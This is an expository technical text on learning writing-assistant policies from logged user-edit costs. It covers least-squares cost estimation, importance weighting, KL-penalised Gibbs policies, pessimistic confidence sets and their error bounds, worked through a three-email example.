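# Learning a policy from observed costs: least-squares cost estimation, confidence sets and robust policy choice

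## Learning from costs logged under another policy

Many deployed systems record what they did and how well it went. A search engine logs the ranking it showed and the links that users clicked; a writing assistant logs the draft it produced and how much the user changed it. Learning from logged costs means using such a record to find a better way of responding without first running new trials. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which a system sees a situation, acts once and observes only the result of that action. It is also the simplest case of offline reinforcement learning, the wider study of how to learn multi-step behaviour from past data.

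Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the practical reason for working from a log. When patients, students or customers are part of the environment, accurate simulators are hard to build, and early trial and error affects real people. A log of normal operation requires no extra trials on them, but the learner cannot go back and try a different response.

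### The user-edit protocol

A writing assistant is a good running example. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes its use as a series of rounds. In each round, the user and the surroundings supply a context x, which is a request such as "write an email declining the meeting", perhaps with the text on the screen and the user's calendar. The assistant returns a response y, and the user edits it into y′ before using it. If the draft needs no edits, y′ = y. The cost of the round is the Levenshtein distance between y and y′, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Gao and colleagues count these in tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model handles as units.

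Edit distance only approximates the user's effort. Correcting a wrong date changes a token or two, however long the user spent looking up the right one. The theory also requires an upper bound on the cost, c_max, but a raw token count grows with the length of the text. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) assume the bound in their analysis and divide the edit distance by the length of the assistant's response in their experiments. That division alone does not guarantee a bound, because a user can replace a short response with a much longer text.

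A policy π is a rule that gives each possible response a probability π(y|x) in each context. The reference policy π_ref is the one that was running while the log accumulated. Contexts come from some distribution ρ, and the user's habits amount to an unknown distribution q(y′|x,y) over edited texts. The log then consists of n triples (x_i, y_i, c_i): a context from ρ, a response from π_ref, and the observed cost. Observed costs are noisy, because two users, or one user on two days, will edit the same draft differently. The cost function averages this noise away, and the expected cost of a policy averages again over contexts and responses:

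c(x,y) = E[Δ_edit(y,y′)], with y′ from q(·|x,y)

J(π) = E[c(x,y)], with x from ρ and y from π(·|x)

In a small invented example, there is a single context and three possible emails, one formal, one short and one bulleted. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and their true expected costs, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The reference policy therefore has an expected cost of 0.45, while a policy that always sent the short email would have an expected cost of 0.3. The task is to find a policy close to that one using only the log.

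### Costs, labels and preferences

When a user edits the formal email, we don't learn what they would have done with the short one. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, call this "bandit feedback" and contrast it with supervised learning. A supervised data set labels each input with the right answer, so one can use a loss function to compute the loss of any output, including outputs that no system ever produced. A logged cost gives direct information only about the output for which it was observed.

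Preference data usually comes from paid annotators who compare model responses and rank them. We can learn from a ranking that one email was better than another, but not by how much. An observed cost measures how bad a single response was, but doesn't identify a better one.

Misra and colleagues point out that user edits are unusual because one log contains all three kinds of feedback. The edited text y′ can serve as a label to imitate, the pair (y, y′) as a preference with y′ as the winner, and the distance between y and y′ as the cost. Imitation assumes that y′ is good, so it goes wrong when users fix only the worst sentence. Using the pair as a preference requires only that y′ improves on y. Learning from cost requires that the distance track the user's dissatisfaction, but the cost doesn't have to come from edits, so any system that can attach a number to its past responses has the data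 for it.

### Why averaging the log cannot grade a new policy

The average of the logged costs estimates J(π_ref), the expected cost of the policy that was already running. Swaminathan and Joachims describe the log as biased and incomplete for evaluating any other policy. It over-represents responses the old policy was more likely to give and contains no feedback on responses it did not give.

Reweighting can remove the bias. If π_ref gives some probability to every response that π might give, then

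J(π) = E[c(x,y) · π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with x from ρ and y from π_ref(·|x).

One can estimate a new policy's cost by weighting each logged cost by the new policy's probability of producing that response, divided by the logging policy's probability. The estimate is right on average but can vary widely. For example, if the logging policy sent the bulleted email with probability 0.02, then evaluating the policy "always send the bulleted email" means multiplying the cost of each bulleted entry by 1/0.02 = 50, and a hundred logged rounds will contain only about two such entries. Jiang and Xie show that in tasks with many steps these ratios multiply, so the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This exponential growth does not arise in a system that answers once per context.

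Reweighting cannot help where π_ref gives a response zero probability. Swaminathan and Joachims note that one can then construct cases in which learning stays suboptimal even with an infinite log. This problem arises when π_ref is a language model that always emits its most probable next token (greedy decoding), since it gives exactly one response per context. Misra and colleagues used greedy decoding to generate their experimental logs.

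The other approach is to fit a function f̂(x,y) to the logged costs and use it to estimate the costs of responses that are not in the log. A fitted function can use the costs logged for one email to estimate costs for similar emails, which the reweighted average cannot do. But Swaminathan and Joachims, citing earlier work, report that fitting a cost function and then optimising the policy against it tends to generalise badly. The three emails show one way this can happen.

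Suppose that users leave a bulleted email untouched one time in five and otherwise rewrite it completely, which gives the true cost of 0.8. The log holds two bulleted emails. The probability that users left both untouched is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In that case the estimated cost is 0, and the worst email of the three looks like the best. A real assistant has many rare responses. If fifty of them are like this one, each logged twice and independently, the chance that at least one has an estimated cost of 0 is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87 per cent, and minimising the estimated cost then selects such a response.

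Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Unbiased estimates do not cure it: *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that the estimated value of the best policy is too favourable even when the estimate for each single policy is right on average. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, put the effect into one inequality. They state it for rewards; for costs the signs reverse. Let Ĵ(π) be the estimated expected cost, π̂ the policy that minimises it, and π* the policy with the lowest true cost. For every policy π,

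J(π̂) = Ĵ(π̂) + [J(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)] ≤ Ĵ(π) + max over π′ of [J(π′) − Ĵ(π′)],

because π̂ has the smallest estimated cost of all. Subtracting J(π*) from both sides and choosing the most favourable π gives

J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ min over π of {[J(π) − J(π*)] + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)]} + max over π of [J(π) − Ĵ(π)].

On the right-hand side, the minimum is small as long as there is one good policy whose cost the estimate does not greatly overstate, but the maximum is small only if the estimate does not greatly understate the cost of any policy. Overestimates are therefore fairly harmless, while a single large underestimate can ruin the choice. More data of the same kind may not help. Buckman and colleagues describe cases where the naive method does poorly even with practically unlimited data from a near-optimal policy, because the log has no information about anything else. They argue that real problems usually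 resemble these cases, since bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and little is known about most policies. This is a plausibility argument rather than a theorem, but it fits text generation well, where almost every possible response is missing from the log.

### The KL penalty and the Gibbs policy

A common first defence is to charge the new policy for moving away from the old one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the move. In a given context it is KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with y from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if π gives a response that π_ref never gives. With a weight β > 0 the objective becomes

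J_β(π) = E[c(x,y) + β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with x from ρ and y from π(·|x).

This objective has an exact minimiser, and a few lines of algebra find it. Fix a context x and define

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(−c(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(−c(x,y)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives c(x,y) = −β log(π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log Z(x). Put this in place of c(x,y) in the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

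E[c(x,y) + β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = β KL(π‖π_β) − β log Z(x).

The last term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero, its minimum, only when π = π_β. So the Gibbs policy π_β is the unique minimiser. It shifts the reference policy's probability from high-cost responses to low-cost ones. For any other policy, the objective exceeds the minimum by exactly β times that policy's divergence from π_β. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) states the same result for rewards, with η in place of 1/β, a notation common in this literature.

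A large β penalises departures heavily and keeps the policy close to π_ref. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the lowest-cost response that π_ref can produce. When costs lie between 0 and c_max, the probability of each response stays between exp(−c_max/β) and exp(c_max/β) times its probability under π_ref. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) lists the equivalent bounds for rewards between 0 and 1. In the email example, c_max is 1, so the largest possible factor is about 2.7 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so the bound restricts the policy very little.

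The table shows this calculation for the three emails. The middle columns use the true costs. The last two columns use the unlucky log, in which the bulleted email has an estimated cost of 0 and the other two estimates happen to be exact. For comparison, the reference policy has an expected cost of 0.450.

| β | Gibbs policy from true costs (formal, short, bulleted) | Expected cost | Gibbs policy from estimated costs (formal, short, bulleted) | True expected cost |
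|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.01 | 0.439 | 0.65, 0.32, 0.03 | 0.446 |
| 0.1 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.00 | 0.351 | 0.12, 0.36, 0.52 | 0.583 |
| 0.02 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.300 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.800 |

With β = 1, the error does little damage, but the policy barely improves on the old one even when the costs are right. With β = 0.1, the true costs would yield a real improvement, but the estimated costs yield a policy worse than the old one. The penalty does not distinguish these two situations, because it depends on the probabilities under π_ref and not on how many entries the log holds. Buckman and colleagues find the same weakness in related methods that penalise distance from the logged behaviour. These methods need not converge to the best policy, even with infinite data.

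### Fit, confidence set, robust choice

We still need a measure of how well the log determines each cost. The method of Misra and colleagues provides one in three steps. First, it fits f̂ to the logged costs by least squares, choosing the candidate function with the smallest average squared error. Second, it forms a confidence set from f̂ and every other candidate that is close enough to f̂ on the logged data to remain plausible. Third, it finds the highest cost that any function in the set gives each policy, and chooses the policy for which this cost plus the KL penalty is lowest. Researchers call this use of the highest cost pessimism.

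*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) follows the same steps with rewards. It fits the rewards by least squares, subtracts a term for uncertainty, and then uses the Gibbs policy for the reduced reward. Both treatments assume for convenience that π_ref, the policy that generated the log, is also the policy the penalty keeps the learner close to. The two could differ, for example if a company logged data under last year's model but wanted to stay close to this year's.

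In the email example, two untouched drafts are weak evidence that bulleted emails have a cost of 0. If users rewrote bulleted emails seven times in ten, they would still leave two in a row untouched 9 per cent of the time, so a cost of 0.7 is hard to rule out. Replacing the estimate of 0 with 0.7, while keeping the other two estimates the same, reduces the share of bulleted emails from 52 per cent to about 0.1 per cent at β = 0.1. The estimate for the short email is based on about 28 log entries, so that email keeps most of its advantage.

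Writers often describe policies chosen in this way as "safe", a word with two meanings in this literature. The first is protection against errors in the estimated cost: with high probability, the policy's true cost is no higher than the pessimistic estimate. Buckman and colleagues use this sense when they link pessimism to safe reinforcement learning. The second is that the policy's expected cost stays below a fixed limit, where the cost measures something like harm and the system pursues a separate goal such as helpfulness. A policy that is safe in the first sense can still break the limit if even the best-supported responses have too high a cost. A policy can also break the limit in use despite satisfying it according to f̂, because f̂ understated the cost of the responses the policy favours. Checking the highest plausible cost against the limit guards against this underestimation.

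## Estimating the cost function by least squares

To fit a cost function, we first choose a cost class F, the set of candidate functions we are willing to consider. In a small problem, F might be a list of a few hundred formulas. For a language model, it might contain every function that a particular neural network can compute as its weights vary. In symbols, the least-squares estimate is

f̂ = argmin over f in F of (1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i,y_i) − c_i)²

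Every observed cost and every candidate's value must lie between −c_max and c_max.

### Why squared error finds the mean

Even the true cost function c(x,y) does not match every noisy observed cost, because it is an average, and squared error is the right criterion for finding an average. For a random cost z with mean m and any fixed guess b,

E[(z − b)²] = E[(z − m)²] + (b − m)².

The noise term E[(z − m)²] is the same for every guess, so the best guess is b = m. In the email example, a bulleted email has a cost of 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8. The expected squared error of a guess b is 0.2b² + 0.8(1 − b)², which is smallest at b = 0.8, the true mean. Minimizing absolute error would instead give the median, which is 1 and doesn't reflect the 20% of bulleted emails that are accepted. We need the mean because a policy's expected cost J(π) is an average.

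Now take a log of 100 entries: 70 formal emails with an average cost of 0.5, 28 short ones with an average of 0.3, and two bulleted ones that users happened to leave untouched. For a candidate that gives the three emails costs a, b and d, the sum of squared errors is a noise term that all candidates share plus

70(a − 0.5)² + 28(b − 0.3)² + 2d².

If F allows any three numbers, the best fit is the three averages, and the bulleted email gets an estimated cost of 0. A smaller class can produce odder estimates. The true costs (0.5, 0.3, 0.8) score 1.28 on this expression because the two bulleted emails happened to have an observed cost of 0. A candidate with costs (0.63, 0.3, 0) scores 1.18, so least squares selects it over the true costs, although it is wrong about two of the three emails. The error bound limits how wrong such a choice can be, given the size of the log and the number of candidates.

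### The error bound for a finite class

Let R(f) = E[(f(x,y) − c(x,y))²] be the expected squared error of a candidate f, with contexts drawn from ρ and responses from π_ref. We want to show that R(f̂) is small. We assume that the log entries are independent, that F is finite, and that F contains the true cost function c (realizability).

For each log entry, compare the candidate's squared error with that of the true cost function:

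Z_i(f) = (f − c_i)² − (c − c_i)² = (f − c)(f + c − 2c_i),

where f and c stand for their values at (x_i,y_i). Given the context and response, c_i has mean c, so the mean of the right-hand side is (f − c)². Averaging over contexts and responses gives E[Z_i(f)] = R(f). The excess loss on the log is therefore an unbiased estimate of the quantity we want, even though we never observe c.

How much can this estimate vary? The factor f + c − 2c_i is at most 4c_max in size. Squaring Z_i then gives

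E[Z_i(f)²] ≤ 16c_max² R(f).

The variance is at most the second moment, so it shrinks as the candidate f approaches the true cost function c. If a user completely rewrites an email that normally needs few changes, both f and c have a large squared error on that entry. But if the two functions nearly agree, almost all of that error cancels in the difference.

Bernstein's inequality takes advantage of small variance. It bounds the gap between an average and its expectation by one term that depends on the standard deviation and another that depends on the range but shrinks as 1/n. Here Z_i differs from its mean by at most 8c_max². Apply the inequality to each candidate with failure probability δ/|F|, and add up the failure probabilities (a union bound). With u = log(|F|/δ), the following holds for all candidates at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

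R(f) ≤ (1/n) Σ_i Z_i(f) + √(32c_max² R(f)u/n) + 8c_max² u/(3n).

The square root is at most R(f)/2 + 16c_max² u/n, because the geometric mean of two numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean. For f̂, the sum of the Z_i is zero or negative, since f̂ fits the log at least as well as every other candidate, including c. Collecting terms gives

R(f̂) ≤ (112/3) · c_max² log(|F|/δ)/n.

Foster and Rakhlin (2023) give the same argument in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* for values between 0 and 1, where the constant is 28/3. The two results agree because the bound grows with the square of the interval's length, and the interval from −c_max to c_max has length 2c_max.

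Hoeffding's inequality gives a weaker bound because it uses only the range of the losses. For costs between 0 and 1, it gives R(f̂) ≤ √(2 log(2|F|/δ)/n), which shrinks as 1/√n. The table compares the two bounds for 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05. The root columns give the square root of each bound, which is on the same scale as the costs.

| Log entries | Bernstein bound on R(f̂) | Root | Hoeffding bound on R(f̂) | Root |
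|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.0092 | 0.096 | 0.046 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000092 | 0.0096 | 0.0046 | 0.068 |

Hoeffding's bound is smaller than Bernstein's for logs of fewer than about 400 entries, though neither is much use at that size. For larger logs the difference matters a great deal. The loss from choosing a policy depends on errors in the cost, not on their squares, so the relevant quantity is the square root of each bound. Halving it takes four times as much data under Bernstein's bound but sixteen times as much under Hoeffding's.

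Misra and colleagues state the error bound as Lemma 8 in their appendix, but the January 2026 version omits the factor 1/n. The printed right-hand side is b·c_max² log(|F|/δ), with b a constant, which does not shrink as the data log grows. This bound is nearly vacuous, since the squared difference between two functions in F can never exceed 4c_max². The omission appears to be a typo, because their later proof uses the correct form, b·c_max² log(|F|/δ)/n. The same lemma defines the confidence set by a sum over the data log rather than an average, so the 1/n is correctly absent there.

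### From finite to infinite classes

The bound depends on the number of candidate functions, not on the number of possible contexts or responses, which for text is practically unlimited. The dependence is only logarithmic, so going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles log|F|. But even a simple class, such as all linear functions of ten features, contains infinitely many candidates, which makes log|F| infinite.

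Covering numbers solve this problem by counting functions only up to a small difference. An ε-cover of F is a finite set of functions such that every member of F lies within ε of one of them at every context and response. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest such set. Replacing a function by its nearest neighbour in the cover changes each squared error by at most 4c_max ε, which equals 4c_max²/n when ε = c_max/n. This change is no larger in order than the bound, so we can apply the finite-class argument to the cover, with log N(ε) in place of log|F|.

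Suppose the cost functions are linear in d features of the context and response, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most c_max. A standard volume argument gives N(ε) ≤ (1 + 2c_max/ε)^d, so at ε = c_max/n, log N(ε) is at most d log(1 + 2n). With 10 features and 10,000 log entries, this bound is about 99, compared with 6.9 for a list of 1,000 candidates. The number of log entries a linear class needs is therefore roughly proportional to its number of features.

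Counting parameters gives no useful bound for a large neural network. With eight billion weights and n = 20,000 log entries, the parameter count divided by n is 400,000, so the bound is far above any possible error. Foster and Rakhlin list other measures of a class's richness, such as Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random noise. These can be smaller than the parameter count, but a guarantee for a particular network still requires a bound on one of them.

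### An average over the old policy's responses

R(f̂) averages squared error over the responses that π_ref gives, so a response that π_ref rarely gives contributes little to it. In the email example, which has a single context, a response with probability p adds p times its squared error to R(f̂), so the error on that response can be as large as √(R(f̂)/p).

With 10,000 entries, the table's bound of 0.0092 limits the error to about 0.11 for the formal email, 0.18 for the short one and 0.68 for the bulleted one. The last figure is much larger than necessary if F allows any three numbers, because the log would contain about 200 bulleted emails, and their average cost would typically be within 0.03 of the truth. But the bound must hold for any class of 1,000 functions, including classes where a better fit to the formal email comes with a worse fit to the bulleted one.

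A response with p = 0 has no error bound. The estimate f̂ still assigns it a cost, based entirely on how the functions in F relate it to logged responses. For example, if F contains only functions of an email's length, f̂ assigns a new kind of email the same cost as logged emails of the same length. Whether this matters depends on how often the new policy uses such responses, which is the question of coverage.

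The assumption of independent entries has a similar problem. If a few heavy users produced most of a log, its 10,000 entries might contain little more information about other users than a few dozen would.

### When the true cost lies outside the class

Realizability is a strong assumption because it requires F to contain a function that gives the exact average cost of every response in every context, including responses that π_ref never produces. Nobody can verify this from a log. The average squared error on new entries doesn't show whether the assumption holds, because it includes the noise. For bulleted emails, even the true cost function has an average squared error of 0.16. If a richer class predicts new logged costs better, the smaller class was missing something, but even if it doesn't, the two classes may still differ on responses outside the log.

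Without realizability, f̂ approaches the candidate with the smallest R(f) as the log grows, but for finite classes it may do so more slowly. Foster and Rakhlin note that least squares then loses the 1/n rate, although a different algorithm, which can combine candidates, keeps it. For example, suppose there is one response with a true cost of 0.5 + ε, and F contains only the constants 0 and 1. The constant 1 has the lower expected squared error, by 2ε. Least squares picks it only if the average logged cost is above 0.5. When ε is about 1/√n, noise can easily push the average below 0.5, which gives an excess loss of order 1/√n. If F also contained the true value, least squares would settle near it much sooner.

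The slower rate is a minor problem compared with what can happen when the policy changes. Consider two candidates for the three emails, whose true costs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8:

- g = (0.6, 0.4, 0.7), which is wrong by 0.1 on every email;
- h = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), which is exact on the formal and short emails and wrong by 0.7 on the bulleted one.

Under π_ref, R(g) = 0.01 and R(h) = 0.02 × 0.49 = 0.0098, so least squares chooses h even with unlimited data. But h assigns the lowest cost to the bulleted email, which is the worst of the three, so a policy that minimises h sends it every time. The function g correctly assigns the lowest cost to the short email.

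*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses this effect, which it calls misspecification amplification. It shows that even when some function in the class is close to the truth everywhere, as g is here, least squares can multiply the error due to misspecification by the density ratio, the factor by which some inputs become more common after the change. For a policy that always sends the bulleted email, that ratio is again 50, and the squared error of h is 0.49, or 49 times that of g. The paper also gives an algorithm, based on robust optimisation, that avoids the amplification and still achieves the best statistical rates.

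Enlarging the class increases log|F| only slowly, but it may also add more functions like h, which fit the logged data well and fail elsewhere. A larger class therefore helps only if the data contain enough evidence to reject those functions.

### Other losses

Least squares gives an error of 0.05 the same weight wherever it occurs, which uses data inefficiently when costs are near zero. If costs lie between 0 and 1, a response with an average cost of 0.02 has a variance of at most 0.02, so its logged costs are often much less noisy than those of a response with an average cost of 0.5. An error of a given size is then easier to detect, and a good loss function should give it more weight.

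Cross-entropy does this. For costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss for predicting f when the observed cost is c_i is

−c_i log f − (1 − c_i) log(1 − f).

The formula is familiar from yes-or-no outcomes, but predicting the mean cost also minimizes its expected value when costs are fractional. Predicting 0.55 when the mean is 0.50 raises the expected loss by about 0.005. Predicting 0.07 when the mean is 0.02 raises it by about 0.026, about five times as much, although the squared error is 0.0025 in both cases.

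Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this does for decisions. Their simplest setting has A possible actions, and the data include the cost of every action, not just the chosen one. Let V* be the expected cost of the best policy. If the learner fits costs by least squares and picks the action with the lowest estimate, the policy's excess cost is at most of order √(A log(A|F|/δ)/n). With cross-entropy, the bound becomes

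√(V* · A log(A|F|/δ)/n) + A log(A|F|/δ)/n.

When V* is close to zero, the first term is also close to zero and the excess cost shrinks as 1/n. Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that squared loss cannot match this rate, and they extend the comparison to offline reinforcement learning. The faster rate would matter for a writing assistant whose best drafts need almost no editing. In the email example, V* is 0.3, so the first term is multiplied by √0.3, or about 0.55, which is a much smaller reduction.

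A learner can also fit the whole distribution of costs by maximum likelihood. The bound then depends on the variance of the cost instead of its mean. If users always changed exactly half of a formal email, its cost would be large but perfectly predictable, and this method could benefit from that predictability where cross-entropy could not. But the class must contain the true distribution of costs for every context and response, which is harder to satisfy than containing the true mean. A class of distributions can also be larger than a class of means.

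Neither loss helps with the two untouched bulleted emails. If F allows any three numbers, minimizing either loss gives an estimated cost of 0 to a response whose logged costs are all 0.

Some systems have no numerical costs at all, only comparisons. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, consider data where people mark which of two responses is less safe. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that they mark y as less safe than y′ is

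σ(c(x,y) − c(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Fitting c by maximum likelihood recovers only differences in cost, because adding the same number to the cost of every response in a context leaves every probability unchanged. The costs (0.5, 0.3, 0.8) and (−0.1, −0.3, 0.2) therefore fit any set of comparisons between the three emails equally well.

This ambiguity is harmless for the KL-penalised objective, because a constant added to all costs in a context cancels out of the Gibbs policy. It matters when the cost has to stay below a limit. Du and colleagues require an average cost of at most 0. Every email is above that limit under the first set of costs, but the formal and short emails are below it under the second. Bounding the size of the costs narrows the range of possible shifts, but usually not to a single value. Edit distance avoids this difficulty because a cost of 0 always means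 that the user changed nothing.

The units differ as well. A Bradley-Terry cost measures how reliably people prefer one response to another, so two responses that differ only slightly can be far apart in cost if everyone prefers the same one. The weight β on the KL penalty has to suit that scale, so a value chosen for edit distances may be far too large or too small.

### What an observed cost measures

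Even a perfect fit recovers only the average of the costs recorded in the log. If those costs come from user edits, the average reflects how much users changed, which can differ from how bad the response was. Gao and colleagues note that people edit drafts to suit their own preferences as well as to correct them. Users also leave errors in place because they are in a hurry or don't notice them.

Suppose two drafts each contain an equally serious error that costs 0.1 to fix. Users catch the error in one draft nine times in ten, but the other draft is so fluent that they catch its error only one time in ten. The average observed costs are therefore 0.09 and 0.01. At β = 0.02, the Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of the fluent draft relative to the other by exp(0.08/0.02), or about 55, so it favors errors that users miss. A longer log would make the estimates of 0.09 and 0.01 more precise but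 would not remove this preference.

Missed errors do serious harm when some faults are systematically harder to notice, but less when users miss all kinds equally often. Misra and colleagues simulate "weak users", who act on only some of their preferences in each round. If users fixed half of all faults, regardless of kind, observed costs would be about half what they should be. The ranking of responses would stay the same, and the Gibbs policy would behave as if β were twice as large.

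Edits for taste cause a different distortion, because c(x,y) averages over users. If half of users accept a draft untouched and the other half rewrite it completely, its average cost is 0.5. If everyone changes another draft by 40 per cent, its average cost is 0.4, so the method ranks it higher even though it satisfies nobody. Including the user's identity or past edits in the context lets the estimated cost differ between users, but each user then contributes only a few entries. Gao and colleagues' system instead infers a written description of a user's preferences from past edits and adds it to the prompt, without fine-tuning the model.

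The way a system records costs can also add errors. For example, if the system logs an abandoned draft as unedited, the worst responses get a cost of 0.

These errors are systematic. Let h(x,y) be the cost we care about. The estimate f̂ can approach c, but the difference c − h stays the same however long the log is. The confidence set does not cover this difference either, because it contains functions that are plausible as the average of the observed costs. Estimating the difference requires a separate measurement, such as having careful reviewers check a random sample of responses, including those that users left untouched.

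## Building the set of plausible cost functions

Least squares returns a single function f̂, but many other candidates usually fit the log almost as well. The confidence set F̂ contains the candidates that stay close to f̂ on the logged contexts and responses:

F̂ = {f in F : Σ_i (f(x_i,y_i) − f̂(x_i,y_i))² ≤ R}

The radius R is of order c_max² log(|F|/δ), where δ is again the failure probability. (R is unrelated to R(f), the expected squared error of a candidate.) R does not depend on the length of the log, but the sum gains a term with every entry. As the log grows, a candidate that differs from f̂ on common responses therefore leaves the set, while one that differs only on responses missing from the log stays in it.

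This definition comes from the appendix of the paper by Misra and colleagues. The main text gives a different formula, which adds up the differences without squaring them and omits the index i. That formula would not work, because positive and negative differences cancel. For example, a log of 10,000 emails might contain 7,000 formal and 2,800 short ones, and a candidate might put the formal cost 0.16 below f̂ and the short cost 0.4 above it. The differences add up to 2,800 × 0.4 − 7,000 × 0.16 = 0, so this candidate would count as plausible although it disagrees with f̂ on 98 per cent of the log. The proofs in the appendix use the squared version, so the omission in the main text is probably a mistake.

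### Why the true cost function is in the set

Misra and colleagues state this result without proof and leave the constant in R unspecified. A short argument supplies both. Let the costs and candidates lie between 0 and 1, and write each observed cost as c_i = c(x_i,y_i) + ξ_i, where the noise ξ_i has mean zero given the context and response. Define

D(f) = Σ_i (f(x_i,y_i) − c(x_i,y_i))²,

the squared distance between a candidate and the true cost function on the log. By realizability c belongs to F, so c belongs to F̂ whenever D(f̂) ≤ R.

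Since f̂ minimises the squared error, it fits the log at least as well as c does:

Σ_i (f̂ − c_i)² ≤ Σ_i (c − c_i)² = Σ_i ξ_i².

Substitute c_i = c + ξ_i on the left and expand. The left-hand side becomes D(f̂) − 2Σ_i ξ_i(f̂ − c) + Σ_i ξ_i², and after cancelling the last term we have

D(f̂) ≤ 2 Σ_i ξ_i (f̂ − c).

So f̂ can be far from c on the log only if the difference between them happens to line up with the noise.

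For a candidate f chosen in advance, this is unlikely. Given the logged contexts and responses, each ξ_i lies in an interval of length 1, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that Σ_i ξ_i(f − c) exceeds √(D(f) log(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. But f̂ depends on the noise, so we need a bound that covers all candidates at once. Allow each one a failure probability of δ/|F| and let u = log(|F|/δ). Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

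Σ_i ξ_i (f − c) ≤ √(D(f)u/2) for every f in F.

Applying this to f̂ gives D(f̂) ≤ √(2D(f̂)u), and therefore

D(f̂) ≤ 2 log(|F|/δ).

For costs between 0 and 1, any radius of at least 2 log(|F|/δ) is large enough. If costs can range from −c_max to c_max, the noise interval has length 2c_max and this threshold becomes 8c_max² log(|F|/δ).

Foster and Rakhlin use a radius of 8 log(|F|/δ) for costs between 0 and 1. Their set is slightly different and also covers logs gathered by a system that learns as it goes. This radius is four times what the argument above requires, which leaves room for optimization error, since training a neural network rarely finds the exact minimum. If the total squared error of f̂ is e above the smallest possible, the same steps give D(f̂) ≤ 2u + 2e, so a radius of 8u still works as long as e is at most 3u.

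### Why its members are accurate on average

F itself contains c, so validity alone is not very useful. We also need every member of F̂ to be close to the true cost function under π_ref.

On the log, f̂ lies within √(2u) of c, and with R = 8u, every member f of the set lies within √(8u) of f̂. By the triangle inequality, f lies within √(8u) + √(2u) = √(18u) of c, so D(f) ≤ 18u.

This bound covers only the logged entries. A candidate could match c on those and still differ from it on the next responses that π_ref gives. Let m be the candidate's expected squared error, E[(f − c)²]. Each squared difference lies between 0 and 1, so the mean of its square is at most m. A version of Bernstein's inequality for non-negative quantities then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

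nm ≤ D(f) + √(2nmu).

The square root is at most nm/2 + u, which gives nm ≤ 2D(f) + 2u. For members of F̂ this means

E[(f − c)²] ≤ 38 log(|F|/δ)/n.

Both results hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2δ. As printed, the lemma of Misra and colleagues omits the factor 1/n here, as does their bound for f̂.

### The radius in numbers

With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, log(|F|/δ) is 16.8 and R = 8 log(|F|/δ) is about 134. The set allows a typical difference from f̂ of up to √(R/n), which is about 0.12 when the log has 10,000 entries and 0.04 when it has 100,000. With fewer than 134 entries, the set excludes no candidates, because two functions with values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1 on each entry.

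Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises R to about 166 and increases the typical disagreement by only 11 per cent. Making the class a thousand times larger increases the disagreement by 19 per cent.

The typical figure is an average over the log, so the disagreement can be larger on some emails than on others. Suppose F contains every function that assigns each of the three emails a cost from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. That makes 101³ candidates, just over a million, so the radius barely changes. A function in F̂ can match f̂ on two of the emails and differ only on the third. If the third email has N entries in the log, the two functions can differ on it by up to √(R/N).

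| Log entries | Formal (70% of entries) | Short (28%) | Bulleted (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.69 | no limit |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

With 10,000 entries, 200 of them for the bulleted email, the set still allows that email almost any cost.

### Linear costs and the ellipsoid

In the email table, an entry for one email tells us nothing about the others. Linear cost functions share information between responses. Let φ(x,y) be a list of d features of the context and response, such as length and formality, and let f_θ(x,y) = θᵀφ(x,y), where θ is a list of d weights. If θ̂ is the least-squares estimate and φ_i stands for φ(x_i,y_i), the confidence set contains the weights that satisfy

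(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ R, where Σ = φ_1φ_1ᵀ + … + φ_nφ_nᵀ.

The confidence set is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂, narrow in directions where the logged features vary a lot and long where they vary little.

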